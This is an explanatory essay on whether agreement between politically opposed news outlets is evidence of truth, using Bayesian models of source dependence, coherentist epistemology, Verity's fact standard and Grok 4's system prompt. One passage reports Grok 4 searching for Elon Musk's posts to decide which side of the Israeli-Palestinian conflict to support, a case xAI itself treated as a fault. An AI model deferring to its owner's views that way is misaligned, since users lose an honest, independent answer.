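# Agreement between ideologically opposed sources as evidence of truth for AI models

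## What is the agreement rule, and who uses it?

Under the agreement rule, a reader treats a claim as true, or very likely true, when news outlets on opposite political sides report it. Many people follow some version of this rule informally. Left-wing and right-wing papers contradict each other so often that when both report an event, it seems safe to assume it happened. Community Notes, the system through which users of the social network X attach corrections to posts, relies on a related idea, agreement among raters who usually disagree. At least one news site has written the rule into its editorial standards. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face a similar choice because they have to decide how the models should treat the large amounts of news they process.

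Whether the habit deserves trust depends on how the agreeing stories came about. Suppose a city's left-leaning newspaper and right-leaning television station both say that the mayor has resigned. The newspaper and the station are *outlets*, organisations that publish news, and the article and the broadcast item are *reports*. Each report has an *original source*, the person, document or observation from which the information first came. If the newspaper's reporter spoke to the deputy mayor and the station's reporter saw a signed letter at city hall, these are *independent reports*, because the reporters gathered the information separately and an error in one report does not make the same error in the other more likely. Each report then *corroborates* the other, meaning it adds confirmation that the other did not already contain.

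But the station's reporter may have read the newspaper's website and reworded the story. In that case the second report is a *copy*, and someone who sees both still has only the deputy mayor's account. In an intermediate case, both reporters phone the deputy. Neither copies the other, but if the deputy has misunderstood the mayor, both reports will be wrong in the same way.

*Slant* is a measured tendency of an outlet or article to favour one political side. Two outlets are *opposed outlets* on a story when their audiences or editorial lines favour opposite sides of the dispute. The newspaper and the station are opposed if the newspaper supports the mayor's party and the station attacks it, but they might well be allies on another story, such as a public subsidy for a stadium. Slant is different from independence, because two opposed outlets can run the same news agency's text, and two outlets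 with identical politics can each send a reporter to city hall. The agreement rule uses slant, which a reader can often guess from an outlet's name, as a stand-in for independence, which a reader can seldom see. The case for or against the rule depends largely on how well slant indicates independence.

### Three strengths of the rule

People who endorse the rule can mean different things by it. In the weakest version, agreement between opposed outlets is some evidence that a claim is true. Someone who learns that both outlets report the resignation should be more confident in it than someone who has seen only one report, though the rule doesn't specify how much more. This version is hard to deny, because it fails only when the second report would have been just as likely to appear if the claim were false, as when a website automatically republishes another's stories.

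PolymarketGuide's *Source Corroboration* states a version of this rule in explaining how bets are settled on Polymarket, a site where people wager on events. The guide describes itself as independent and names no author, so its advice shouldn't be taken as Polymarket's own policy. It usefully distinguishes "independent corroboration", in which outlets confirm a claim through their own reporting, from "cross-spectrum corroboration", in which left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets report the same facts. Its example of the second is NPR, BBC News and Fox News. The guide says only that cross-spectrum corroboration increases confidence. It doesn't seem to require it, since the example of a valid consensus in PolymarketGuide's *A Consensus of Credible Reporting* is Reuters, The New York Times and The Guardian, none of which is right-leaning.

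A more ambitious version treats agreement as *strong evidence*. The reader should end up nearly certain, and more confident than if two like-minded outlets had agreed. This is justified only if opposed outlets rarely make the same mistake, whether because they gather their information separately or because each would like to expose the other's errors. That might be false, and one could test it by collecting claims on which opposed outlets agreed and counting how many turned out to be wrong.

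The boldest version defines a fact as whatever both sides report, so no count of errors could refute it. Suppose both outlets announce the resignation, but the mayor has not resigned. Under the evidential versions, the reader had evidence for something false, whereas under this definition the resignation was a fact until one of the outlets ran a correction. If the mayor has resigned but only the newspaper has reported it, the resignation is not yet a fact under this definition.

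This definition fails as an account of truth, and it would be uncharitable to assume anyone means it that way. It makes much more sense as an editorial standard. Editors need a test that their staff can apply before a story goes out, and staff can check whether both sides report something far more easily than whether it happened. But calling something a "fact" still tells readers that it is true. Anyone who uses the definition in practice is therefore relying on agreement being strong evidence, which requires that opposed sources rarely make the same mistake.

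### How the question reaches a language model

Training adjusts a language model's internal numbers so that it predicts text better. The training text includes many reports of the same events, and many of these are copies. Ordinary training has no step that identifies which reports are based on separate reporting, so repetition can affect a model even when it adds no new information.

The problem is easier to see when a chatbot searches the web. The software places text from the pages it finds in the model's input, beside the user's question. The model then has to write one answer from pages that can be numerous and may agree, conflict or copy one another. In *Grok*, a post on a blog about programming and AI, Willison (2025) describes asking Grok 4, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, for a one-word answer to a single question about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The searches returned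 10 web pages and 19 posts from X.

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 2% of US adults said they often got news from AI chatbots, 7% said sometimes and 16% said rarely. Only 24% of those who got news from chatbots said they found it easy to determine what was true. If a model mistook five copies of one report for five independent confirmations, most of its readers would not easily notice.

### Verity's definition of a fact

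The clearest example of the rule in use is Verity, a news site that aims to separate fact from "spin". Its publisher is the Improve the News Foundation, a US nonprofit that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded in October 2020. *Verity*, the foundation's own entry for the Shorty Awards (a digital media prize), lists the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, as the main donor.

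When a controversy is about what happened, Verity's *Glossary* defines facts as what "sources on opposite sides" of it agree on. Its example is a story about abortion in the United States, where the sources are the outlets CNN and Fox News. Whatever the two sides dispute goes into separate "narratives", in which Verity's editors try to present each side's strongest case.

Verity treats controversies about what somebody said differently. It prefers a primary source, a first-hand account from a person or organisation that took part in the event or witnessed it, and treats as fact only that this source made the claim. If a defence ministry announces that it has shot down thirty drones, Verity treats it as fact that the ministry said so, but not yet that the drones were shot down. This is a good safeguard, because much political news consists of claims by interested parties. The glossary is slightly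 inconsistent, because its separate entry for "primary source" adds that the person or organisation has no vested interest in the issue, which would exclude the ministry and most politicians. Verity must use the broader definition in practice, because the narrower one would leave it with very few people to quote.

According to the award entry, Verity starts with primary sources such as official documents and court filings, and turns to agreement between opposing sides when those sources are unavailable or disputed. The agreement rule is therefore a fallback, although readers presumably want help most with disputed cases.

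In an older description of the site, Verity editors extracted the key facts "that all articles agree on", so one dissenting outlet could block a claim. The newer wording requires agreement between opposing sides, so a claim can pass even if one outlet disagrees. It does not specify how many outlets on each side must agree, or whether an outlet that ignores a story counts as agreeing.

Verity's *Behind the Scenes*, a lesson for school classes, gives a worked example from the protests in Cameroon in October 2025. Its sample fact is that protesters accused President Paul Biya, aged 92 and in power since 1982, of electoral fraud, while the constitutional council rejected the opposition's complaints. Al Jazeera, which Verity counts as leaning against the establishment, and Reuters, which it counts as favouring it, agree on this. The agreed fact is fairly modest, since it leaves open whether there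 was fraud, which is what the protests were about. The pairing is also debatable, because the controversy was between Biya's government and its opponents, and neither outlet obviously speaks for one of them.

Verity distinguishes agreement from truth. Its *FAQs* introduce the fact standard with the remark that top physicists believed in the wrong theory of gravity for centuries. The site offers this example of experts agreeing and being mistaken as a reason for humility about its own task.

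The labels in the Cameroon example come from a second axis of bias. Besides left and right, Verity places outlets on a scale from pro-establishment to establishment-critical, according to whether they normally accept or challenge claims by governments, large corporations and other powerful bodies. The foundation says both axes came from its machine-learning analysis of a million news articles. The second axis matters to the agreement rule because Verity describes the establishment view as "what all big parties and powers agree on". CNN and Fox News would therefore be expected to agree whenever both have adopted an establishment view, whether or not it is true. A check across the left-right divide cannot detect this, but one that includes establishment-critical outlets might.

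Verity uses AI for much of the preparatory work. Its software groups articles from about 5,000 publications by event, looks for factual claims that the outlets share and drafts a story, which human editors review and revise. To place outlets on the two axes, the foundation prompts ChatGPT (version 4.1) to act as a "top-tier newspaper editor" and score each outlet from 1 to 5 on each axis, or answer "unknown". Staff check a random selection of the scores and compare them where possible with outside ratings, such as those of AllSides, a company that rates the political bias of outlets. A language model therefore helps decide which outlets are opposed and propose what they agree on, though the editors have the final say.

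There is some outside evidence that the result is balanced. According to the award entry, AllSides gave Verity a bias rating of −0.02, close to the centre, in August 2025 after a blind test with 859 participants and an editorial review. This rating measures slant, not how often the claims that Verity lists as facts are true.

### What xAI asked of Grok 4

In July 2025 xAI gave Grok instructions that can look like the agreement rule. They were in its *system prompt*, the text a developer places before every conversation to steer a chatbot's behaviour. An update two months earlier had warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). xAI changed the prompt again over the 4 July weekend, and Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on 9 July, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things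 on X?* (Czopek, 2025). The July prompt for Grok 3 already called for "diverse sources representing all parties", as quoted by Business Today (2025).

Grok 4 would repeat its prompt to users who asked, and Willison posted a copy on 11 July under the account name simonw (2025). Under this prompt, when a controversial question requires a search, Grok is to "search for a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders". It is also to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased".

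The first of these sentences is an instruction to collect sources from across the parties to a dispute, who need not be news outlets. The second is about opinions, so on a plain reading it does not cover a newspaper's report that a vote took place. Neither sentence specifies what Grok should conclude when its sources agree. A model could obey both and then treat unanimous coverage as proof, as a mild reason for belief, or even, if it stretched the warning about bias, as a sign that the media share a prejudice. Another line permits politically incorrect claims if they are "well substantiated", without explaining what would substantiate them.

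Grok did not always look for a range of sources. When Willison asked which side Grok supported, it searched for Musk's posts on the conflict before answering "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked instead which side "one" should support, Grok ran three web searches and two searches of X, then produced a table of arguments for each side with an added column headed "Balanced/Substantiated Reality". To fill that column, Grok had to decide which claims were established, and the prompt had given it no method for doing so.

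xAI treated the searches for Musk's views as a fault. By 13 July, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025), the company had revised the prompt and promised a fix to the underlying model. One new line required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". "Independent" there meant independent of Musk, xAI and earlier versions of Grok. It had nothing to do with whether the reports that Grok retrieved were independent of one another.

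## How much should agreement between sources raise confidence in a claim?

If agreement between outlets is evidence, it has a strength, and probability theory offers a way to calculate it. The calculation needs two estimates for each report: how likely the outlet would be to publish it if the claim were true, and how likely if the claim were false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then combines them. It is simplest in terms of odds. A claim with a probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, one chance of being true for every nine of being false. The rule is:

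odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose each outlet in a city has a 0.8 probability of reporting that the mayor has resigned if the claim is true, and a 0.1 probability if it is false. One report has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. For a reader who initially gave the claim a 10% probability, the report raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 8 to 9, a probability of about 47%.

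If a second outlet reports the resignation, and the reports are independent, the reader multiplies the odds by 8 again. The combined ratio is 64, the odds are 64 to 9, and the probability is about 88%. A third independent report would raise it to about 98%. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to weighing evidence in criminal cases, uses logarithms so that independent pieces of evidence add instead of multiplying. Ten weak pieces can then equal one strong piece. The ten may even be preferable in practice, because doubts about whether evidence is what it seems reduce the value of weak pieces less than that of a strong one. But this advantage disappears if the same doubt applies to all ten.

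### When the ratios multiply

In general, the ratio for two reports is the ratio for the first multiplied by the ratio for the second *given the first*:

ratio for both = [P(R₁ | true) / P(R₁ | false)] × [P(R₂ | R₁, true) / P(R₂ | R₁, false)]

Here P(R₂ | R₁, true) is the probability that the second outlet reports the claim, given that the first reported it and the claim is true. Multiplying 8 by 8 is justified only if the first report doesn't change the value of the second bracket. This holds when the reports are independent both if the claim is true and if it is false, a condition called *conditional independence*.

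Reports can meet this condition and still be correlated. In *Coherence & Confirmation*, Poston (2021) gives the example of a son who tells his father about a leak in the bathroom. The father should now expect his daughter to report a leak too, since there probably is one. But if he already knew whether there was a leak, the son's report would not change what he expects the daughter to say.

Sources that have had no contact can still fail to be conditionally independent, though people often treat the two as the same. *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning* (Schubert and Olsson, 2013) explains independence as witnesses not having talked to or otherwise influenced each other beforehand. The two reporters who phone the same mistaken deputy mayor fit that description, yet a false report from one makes a false report from the other much more likely.

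The philosopher Alvin Goldman used the two-bracket formula in *Experts* (2001) to ask when the number of experts on one side should sway a layperson. His extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower is certain to agree whether the belief is true or false, so the second bracket is 1 / 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence, even though the follower is exactly as reliable as the guru. The same can happen when the copying is only partial. If a station repeats 40% of the newspaper's stories, and is no more likely to repeat the true ones than the false ones, the bracket is 0.4 / 0.4, which is also 1.

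The station adds evidence only if it is more likely to repeat the newspaper's claim when the claim is true than when it is false. According to Goldman, this can happen when the station has its own way of learning the facts or when it critically examines the newspaper's story. A station that got the story from the newspaper still adds some evidence if it phones city hall and would have dropped the story had a clerk denied it.

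In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent sources does not always hold and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. At least one kind of copying carries information even when nobody checks the story again. If a station repeats stories only from newspapers with good records, its choice of a newspaper is some evidence that the newspaper is reliable, and so that the story is true. The formula can accommodate this, because such a station is more likely to repeat true stories than false ones.

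### When one story may lie behind every report

Readers rarely know whether outlets worked separately. One can represent this uncertainty with a number *c*, the probability that all the outlets are reprinting a single story. That story appears with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, and every outlet then carries it. With probability 1 − *c* the outlets work independently, as before. When *n* outlets all report the claim, the likelihood ratio is:

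[0.8*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.8ⁿ] / [0.1*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.1ⁿ]

If *c* is 0.2, two reports give (0.16 + 0.512) / (0.02 + 0.008) = 24. The table compares this case with full independence, starting from a probability of 10%.

| Outlets reporting, with none silent | Ratio if independent | Ratio if *c* = 0.2 | Probability of the claim if *c* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 47% |
| 2 | 64 | 24 | 73% |
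| 3 | 512 | about 27 | 75% |
| 5 | 32,768 | about 21 | 70% |
| 10 | about 1 billion | about 12 | 58% |
| 20 | about 10¹⁸ | about 8.5 | 48% |

The second report multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 8, and the third adds very little. From the fourth onwards, each additional outlet that agrees makes the claim less probable, and the combined evidence weakens towards the strength of a single report.

This happens because copying becomes the best explanation for why all the outlets agree. Outlets that work separately each miss one true story in five, so all ten would report a real resignation only about 11% of the time, and a false one about once in ten billion times. Outlets that reprint one story produce ten matching reports as easily as two. For the reader who began at 10%, the probability that the outlets are reprinting one story is 20% after one report, 37% after two, 80% after ten and 97%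 after twenty. Once the reader is nearly sure they are reprinting, twenty reports are about as strong evidence as one.

Even a small *c* greatly reduces the ratio when there are many reports. If *c* is 0.01, the ratio falls from 64 to about 59 for two reports, but from about a billion to about 114 for ten.

Several of the model's assumptions are open to question. It treats all outlets as equally reliable, and it assumes that either all of them copy or none do, when in reality some copy and others don't. It assumes that nobody checks a story before reprinting it, and that reprinting is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. It also assumes that the reader has counted every outlet that could have reported the claim. A reader who finds ten reports through a search engine doesn't know how many other outlets could have run the story but didn't, unlike a reader who knows that all ten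 outlets in a city ran it.

The fall in the last rows also depends on the assumption that independent outlets sometimes miss true stories. If every outlet instead reports every true claim, and reports false ones with probability 0.125, a single report still has a ratio of 8. But with *c* at 0.2, the combined ratio climbs towards 40 and never falls. So when an event is too important for any outlet to ignore, unanimous coverage is not suspicious in itself, though the possibility of a shared story still limits how much that coverage can raise confidence.

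*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) finds the same pattern in a model of police line-ups. In the model, which draws on earlier experiments, a witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and about 13% if innocent. There is also a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, for instance because the suspect is conspicuous, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and then declines as more witnesses agree. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

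A biased line-up carries no information about guilt, so confidence eventually returns to its starting level. A reprinted news story still contains one reporter's work, so the ratio in the mayor example falls to 8 rather than 1. Gunn and colleagues also consider a failure that makes a test less accurate but not useless. In that case, confidence dips and then rises again as the weakened results accumulate. The same would happen with news if outlets that reprint stories sometimes checked them and dropped the false ones.

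The same paper applies the analysis to a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant condemned by every judge went free. A court for capital cases normally had 23 judges, and the calculation suggests that the rule had a sound statistical basis, although judges who discuss a case are not independent. The mayor example shows a similar effect. If four outlets report the resignation and a fifth is silent, the five cannot all be reprinting one story, and the ratio is about 910, compared with 21 when all five report it. The figure of 910 is unreliable because real outlets often ignore stories that others copy. But a little disagreement can be reassuring, because it suggests that the sources were capable of disagreeing.

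### Sources that are partly dependent

Many cases fall between direct copying and separate reporting. If two reporters phone the same deputy mayor, one reporter's mishearing does not carry over to the other, so the second call adds some evidence. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a study of whether AI systems are conscious, makes this point with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. Two different papers relying on the same wire report would give him more evidence than a second copy, but less than separate reporting would.

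Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much more evidence three agreeing reports of one source provide than a single report. In their model, the source is right or wrong about a yes-or-no question, and each report passes on what the source says with some chance of error. Every report is right 65% of the time, but the correlation between the reports' successes and failures varies. When the correlation is zero, three agreeing reports are worth three independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3 they are worth 1.70, at 0.6 they are worth 1.27, and at 1 they are worth one. Counting each source only once therefore discards evidence unless the reports are perfect copies.

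The mayor example gives similar values on the same scale. When *c* is 0.2, two agreeing reports are worth about 1.5 independent ones, three are worth 1.6 and ten are worth 1.2.

If several numerical estimates of the same quantity have errors with correlation ρ between each pair, then *n* estimates carry as much information as *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent ones. Shao and colleagues credit this formula to Clemen and Winkler. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper about false positives in AI-assisted science, points out that the equivalent number of independent estimates can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred estimates are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and a thousand to about ten.

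Under the formula, the value of agreement levels off, whereas in the mayor example it falls. This is because the formula treats the degree of dependence as known, so another matching estimate adds a little information but can't reveal that the estimates are more closely connected than the reader thought. A reader of news usually has to infer the dependence from the reports themselves, so the mayor example is the closer analogy.

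Even mild dependence can change a conclusion. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) examines process tracing, a social science method for testing explanations of single cases. It gives the same event reported in different sources as one example of dependent observations. In its worked case, the Bayes factor, a kind of likelihood ratio, is 20.67 if all the observations are independent, just above the paper's threshold of 20. It falls to 13.78 at a correlation of 0.02 and to 2.21 at 0.30.

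### Why errors coincide, and what political opposition removes

Two outlets can make the same mistake for at least three reasons. One may copy the other. Both may rely on the same source, such as the deputy mayor, a police statement or a leaked document. Or they may share a motive. If both want the mayor gone, both may run a rumour that neither has confirmed.

Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, shows how a motive can produce agreement without collusion. If lying witnesses all had a strong reason to accuse one suspect, and no reason to accuse anyone else, we would expect them to name the same person. A reader who knew about the motive could allow for it by giving each report a lower ratio. A reader who only suspects it, like the reader above, has to ask whether the agreement shows that the claim is true or only that something has affected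 both reports.

Choosing outlets with opposite politics makes it less likely that they share a political motive for reporting something false. If a newspaper supports the mayor and a station attacks the mayor, they are unlikely both to want a false story about the mayor resigning, though both may want an exciting story. But they could still buy the same agency text or phone the same deputy, so their agreement may come from copying or a common source. How often this happens has to be measured.

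Suppose that *c* in the formula is again 0.2, made up of 0.1 for copying, 0.05 for a common source and 0.05 for a common motive, and that in each case the outlets in effect publish a single story. Choosing opposed outlets removes the common motive and reduces *c* to 0.15. The ratio for two reports then rises from 24 to about 28, and the reader's probability rises from 73% to 76%. With full independence, it would be 88%. This split of *c* is invented, and opposition would help much more if a common motive were the main danger. Opposition may also do more than remove a shared motive when an outlet reports something that damages its own side.

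The philosopher Zach Barnett argues that if one could have predicted with certainty that two people would agree, their shared opinion is worth no more than either opinion alone. By this test, two papers that always endorse the same party's account count as one source, and so do two opposed papers that automatically publish everything from the same agency. Political opposition makes agreement harder to predict on some subjects, but a shared agency contract can still make it predictable on others.

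### Can agreement create credibility?

In the examples so far, each outlet has been more likely to report true claims than false ones. Philosophers have long debated whether agreement could still be evidence of truth without that reliability. In 1946 C. I. Lewis argued that unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make it highly probable, provided each has at least a little credibility. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that the witnesses need no initial credibility. He thought that if they really are independent, enough agreement leaves the truth of the story as its only available explanation.

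Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that agreement between witnesses cannot raise the probability of a claim if the witnesses are independent and have no individual credibility, as those conditions are usually understood. Olsson's *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002) and later work extended the result. If a witness's report does not change the probability of a claim, its likelihood ratio is 1. If the reports are also conditionally independent, their ratios multiply, and the product is still 1 however many witnesses there are.

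Roche describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects, in which twenty witnesses, who have not colluded, all name Smith. If none of them has any individual credibility, the probability that Smith is guilty stays at 10%. With ten suspects, a witness without credibility is right only a tenth of the time, no better than someone drawing names from a hat. The result can seem strange because twenty such witnesses are very unlikely all to name Smith by chance, but this is equally unlikely whether he is guilty or innocent.

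Huemer later reconsidered the need for independence in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* Requiring independence was meant to exclude witnesses who copy each other, but a weaker condition also excludes them. It requires that, given that one witness makes a claim, the other is more likely to make it if it is true than if it is false. Agreement can then support a claim even when neither report would do so alone.

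Suppose two outlets each report a true claim half the time, independently, but exactly one of them reports any false claim. A report from either outlet has a ratio of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. Reports from both would prove the claim, because they never both report a false one. Opposed outlets might behave a little like this if each side's outlets won't print falsehoods that suit the other side. Silence from both outlets would also prove the claim, an odd result that worried Huemer. He avoids it by redefining a witness without credibility as one whose report has no effect *when the other witness does not confirm it*.

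Poston accepts the theorem but disputes the lesson others draw from it. One night he saw a curious shadow in his son's bedroom and dismissed it. A day later the toddler said something like "snake", and a few days after that his daughter said it too, apparently in play. None of this persuaded him until he connected the three events, and a search then turned up a snake. Poston thinks that noticing how reports fit together can make each of them relevant when it previously seemed not to be. This is a plausible account of how people change their minds, but it does not show that the toddler's remark had a ratio of exactly 1. The remark may have been evidence that was too weak to notice.

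In *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, Poston (2021) replaces probabilities with Paul Thagard's model, which scores how well hypotheses explain the evidence. The hypotheses that a witness is truthful and that the witness is misleading score equally when there is one report of unknown reliability, but truthfulness scores higher when several reports match, which captures BonJour's intuition. However, the scores are not probabilities, so they do not measure how confident a reader should be.

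The theorem matters for news mainly as a warning about outlets that would publish a claim whether or not it were true. If a site runs every damaging rumour about the mayor, its report has a ratio close to 1. Reports from ten such sites should barely raise confidence in a rumour, even if the sites are independent of one another.

### Odd stories and matching details

Agreement between several independent witnesses may inspire more confidence in an initially implausible report than in a more plausible one. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning.

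For example, two independent witnesses might each name the culprit correctly half the time and otherwise pick an innocent suspect at random. With ten suspects, two accusations against Smith make Smith's guilt 90% probable. With a hundred suspects, Smith is much less likely to be guilty before anyone testifies, but the same two accusations make Smith's guilt 99% probable, because two mistaken witnesses would rarely pick the same name from so many. This can't happen in the mayor example, because the probability of a false report is fixed at 0.1 however strange the claim is.

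Philosophers disagree about how far the principle extends. According to Olsson, L. Jonathan Cohen held that the less probable a piece of information is, the more confident one may be when two witnesses agree on it. Olsson criticised this view. In *Too odd (not) to be true?*, Bovens, Fitelson and colleagues (2002) doubted that Cohen had meant this, but argued that the view contains a good deal of truth when the witnesses are independent in the standard sense. Olsson replied that they had improved the model but had not successfully defended Cohen.

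*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) shows that the proofs of Huemer and Olsson do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. Suppose that two witnesses with no established credibility both say that Smith did it and that the robber wore one green shoe. It would be a remarkable coincidence for both to invent the shoe, so the match suggests that both saw the robber. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, similarly argues that when two witnesses give the same unusual account that would clear a defendant, one should assess their testimony jointly, because they are unlikely to have made it up separately.

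All of this depends on the witnesses being independent. A witness who copies another will repeat the green shoe along with everything else, and editors look for shared oddities, such as a misspelt name, as signs of copying. If there is a 20% chance that one witness is repeating the other, the two accusations make the probability of Smith's guilt 71% with ten suspects and 75% with a hundred, compared with 90% and 99% without copying. Matching oddities make coincidence an unlikely explanation for agreement, but the reader still has to decide whether the accounts match because they are true or because one was copied.

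### Why no coherence score guarantees truth

One might hope to avoid these judgements by scoring how well a set of reports fits together and trusting the highest-scoring sets. Philosophers have proposed many such measures of *coherence*, and two of the simplest differ over whether the content of an agreement matters. Suppose again that there are ten equally likely suspects. Two witnesses say that Steve did it, and two others say that it was Steve, Martin or David. Olsson's measure is based on the overlap between statements, so it gives both pairs the maximum score of 1. Tomoji Shogenji's measure also gives more specific claims a higher score, so the first pair gets 10 and the second about 3.3. Olsson suggests that his measure captures the degree of agreement and Shogenji's how striking it is.

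No measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of statements is more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent, individually credible and equally reliable across the two sets. Bovens and Hartmann and, separately, Olsson proved this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains. Bovens and Hartmann constructed two sets of three statements, one of which is more probable when the witnesses are fairly unreliable and the other when they are more reliable. A score that ignores the witnesses' reliability must therefore rank the sets wrongly in one of the two cases.

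Coherence could still be a useful guide, even though the theorems rule out a guarantee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost all the established measures of coherence, higher coherence went with higher probability in most cases. Schubert and Olsson argue that coherence may be better evidence that the witnesses are reliable than that their statements are true. They prove this for Shogenji's measure when either all the witnesses are reliable or none of them is.

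Huemer rejects the theorems' assumption that coherence depends only on the content of the statements. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* he compares two witnesses who independently make the same claim with one witness who makes it twice. The content is the same in both cases, but only the two witnesses provide corroboration. A program that scored news stories only by comparing their content would wrongly give two independent reports the same score as one report and its copy.

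## Why might opposed interests make agreement more telling?

In the mayor example, agreement between opposed outlets was slightly stronger evidence than agreement between allied ones, and only because opposed outlets were less likely to share a motive. Opposition can matter much more when an outlet publishes a *report against interest*, meaning one that damages its own side. When opposed outlets agree, such a report often provides most of the evidence.

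Suppose the claim is that a right-wing candidate for governor hid a large donation. A left outlet is glad to run the story, and its editors don't look hard for reasons to drop it. It would therefore report the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.45 if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 2. A right outlet would report the claim with probability 0.5 if it were true and only 0.05 if it were false, a ratio of 10. These numbers are invented, and the table assumes that the reports are independent and that the reader initially gives the claim a 10% probability of being true.

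| Outlets reporting | Whom the claim hurts | Combined ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One left | The right | 2 | 18% |
| Two left | The right | 4 | 31% |
| One right | The right | 10 | 53% |
| One left, one right | The right | 20 | 69% |
| Two right | The right | 100 | 92% |
| One left, one right | Neither side | 4 | 31% |

The right outlet is worth 10 alone as evidence, and adding the left outlet only doubles that. The opposed pair is worth five times as much as the two left outlets because it includes the right outlet, even though the difference seems to support the agreement rule. A second right outlet would add far more than the left outlet does, but the agreement rule would give two right outlets no special credit because they are on the same side.

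The right outlet's reluctance to run stories that damage its own side makes its agreement more telling only if it blocks a larger share of false stories than of true ones. If the outlet ran half as many damaging stories as the left outlet, whether true or false, it would publish a true one with probability 0.45 and a false one with probability 0.225. Its ratio would then be 2, the same as the left outlet's. The ratio of 10 rests on the assumption that its editors demand better evidence for stories that hurt their own side.

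The figure of 10 also assumes that the reader hasn't checked whether the left outlet ran the story. If the left outlet ignored a story it would normally be eager to run, the combined ratio is only 10 × (0.1 / 0.55), or about 1.8. So the left outlet's report is useful partly because its silence would have been evidence against the story.

Now suppose the candidate is an independent whom both parties want to defeat. Each outlet is now as eager as the left outlet was before, so each report has a ratio of 2 and the pair has a combined ratio of 4. The outlets are still political opponents, but they have the same interest in this claim. The same can happen with a right-wing candidate if the right outlet supports a rival for the party's nomination. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the outlets have opposed interests in the particular claim, so a reader or language model that looked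 only at their reputations would give these pairs a combined ratio of 20 instead of 4.

Most of the agreement would also be about claims that suit both sides. With these numbers, both outlets would report 81% of the true claims that suit them both and 20% of the false ones. For claims that hurt the right, they would both report 45% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones. If the two kinds of claim were equally common, and 10% of each kind were true, four in five of the claims that both outlets reported would suit both sides, and only 31% of those would be true.

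### Can an opponent keep a source honest?

The calculation treats the outlets' habits as fixed, but having an opponent might also change them. If fear of contradiction made the left outlet drop half its false stories, its ratio would double to 4 and the opposed pair's combined ratio would be 40.

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies this possibility with two experts who know the truth and a decision maker who doesn't. The experts can say anything without penalty. Each has a *bias*, the distance between the decision the expert wants and the one that is best for the decision maker.

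For example, suppose a council has to choose a level of spending on bridge repairs between 0 and 1. The best level equals the true need, which an engineer knows, and every level of need is equally likely. The engineer wants spending to be 1/40 above the need. If the council believed precise figures, the engineer would inflate them, so only a rough range is credible. At best, the council learns whether the need is below 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.3, between 0.3 and 0.6, or above 0.6, and spends the midpoint of that range.

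With these ranges, the engineer has no reason to lie. If the need is exactly 0.6, the engineer wants spending of 0.625, halfway between the midpoints 0.45 and 0.8. The engineer prefers 0.45 for any need in the range just below 0.6, and prefers 0.8 for any need above it. The council's average squared error is 0.0083. An engineer with a bias of 1/9 can reveal only whether the need is above or below 5/18, which raises the council's error to 0.0332.

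Consulting both engineers would help the council slightly if neither knew about the other, because it could combine their ranges and reduce the error to 0.0081. But when each knows that the other is also advising, the smallest error the council can achieve using both engineers' advice is 0.0247, about three times the error with the less biased engineer alone. The more biased engineer's exaggeration distorts the ranges, and the less biased one responds by revealing less. Krishna and Morgan compare this to bad money driving out good. In their model, a second expert biased in the same direction never helps, and the council does best to listen only to the less biased one.

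A second expert with the opposite bias can give the first a reason to tell the truth. Suppose the first adviser wants spending to be below the need and the second wants it to be 0.1 above. The council adopts the first adviser's figure unless the second proposes one at least 0.2 higher, in which case it adopts the second's. If the need is 0.5, the second adviser wants 0.6. If the first adviser truthfully says 0.5, the second has no reason to object, because the lowest objection the council would accept is 0.7, which is no closer to 0.6. If the first adviser says 0.45 instead, the second can get 0.65, which is closer to 0.6 than 0.45 is. Understating the need would therefore raise spending, so the first adviser tells the truth.

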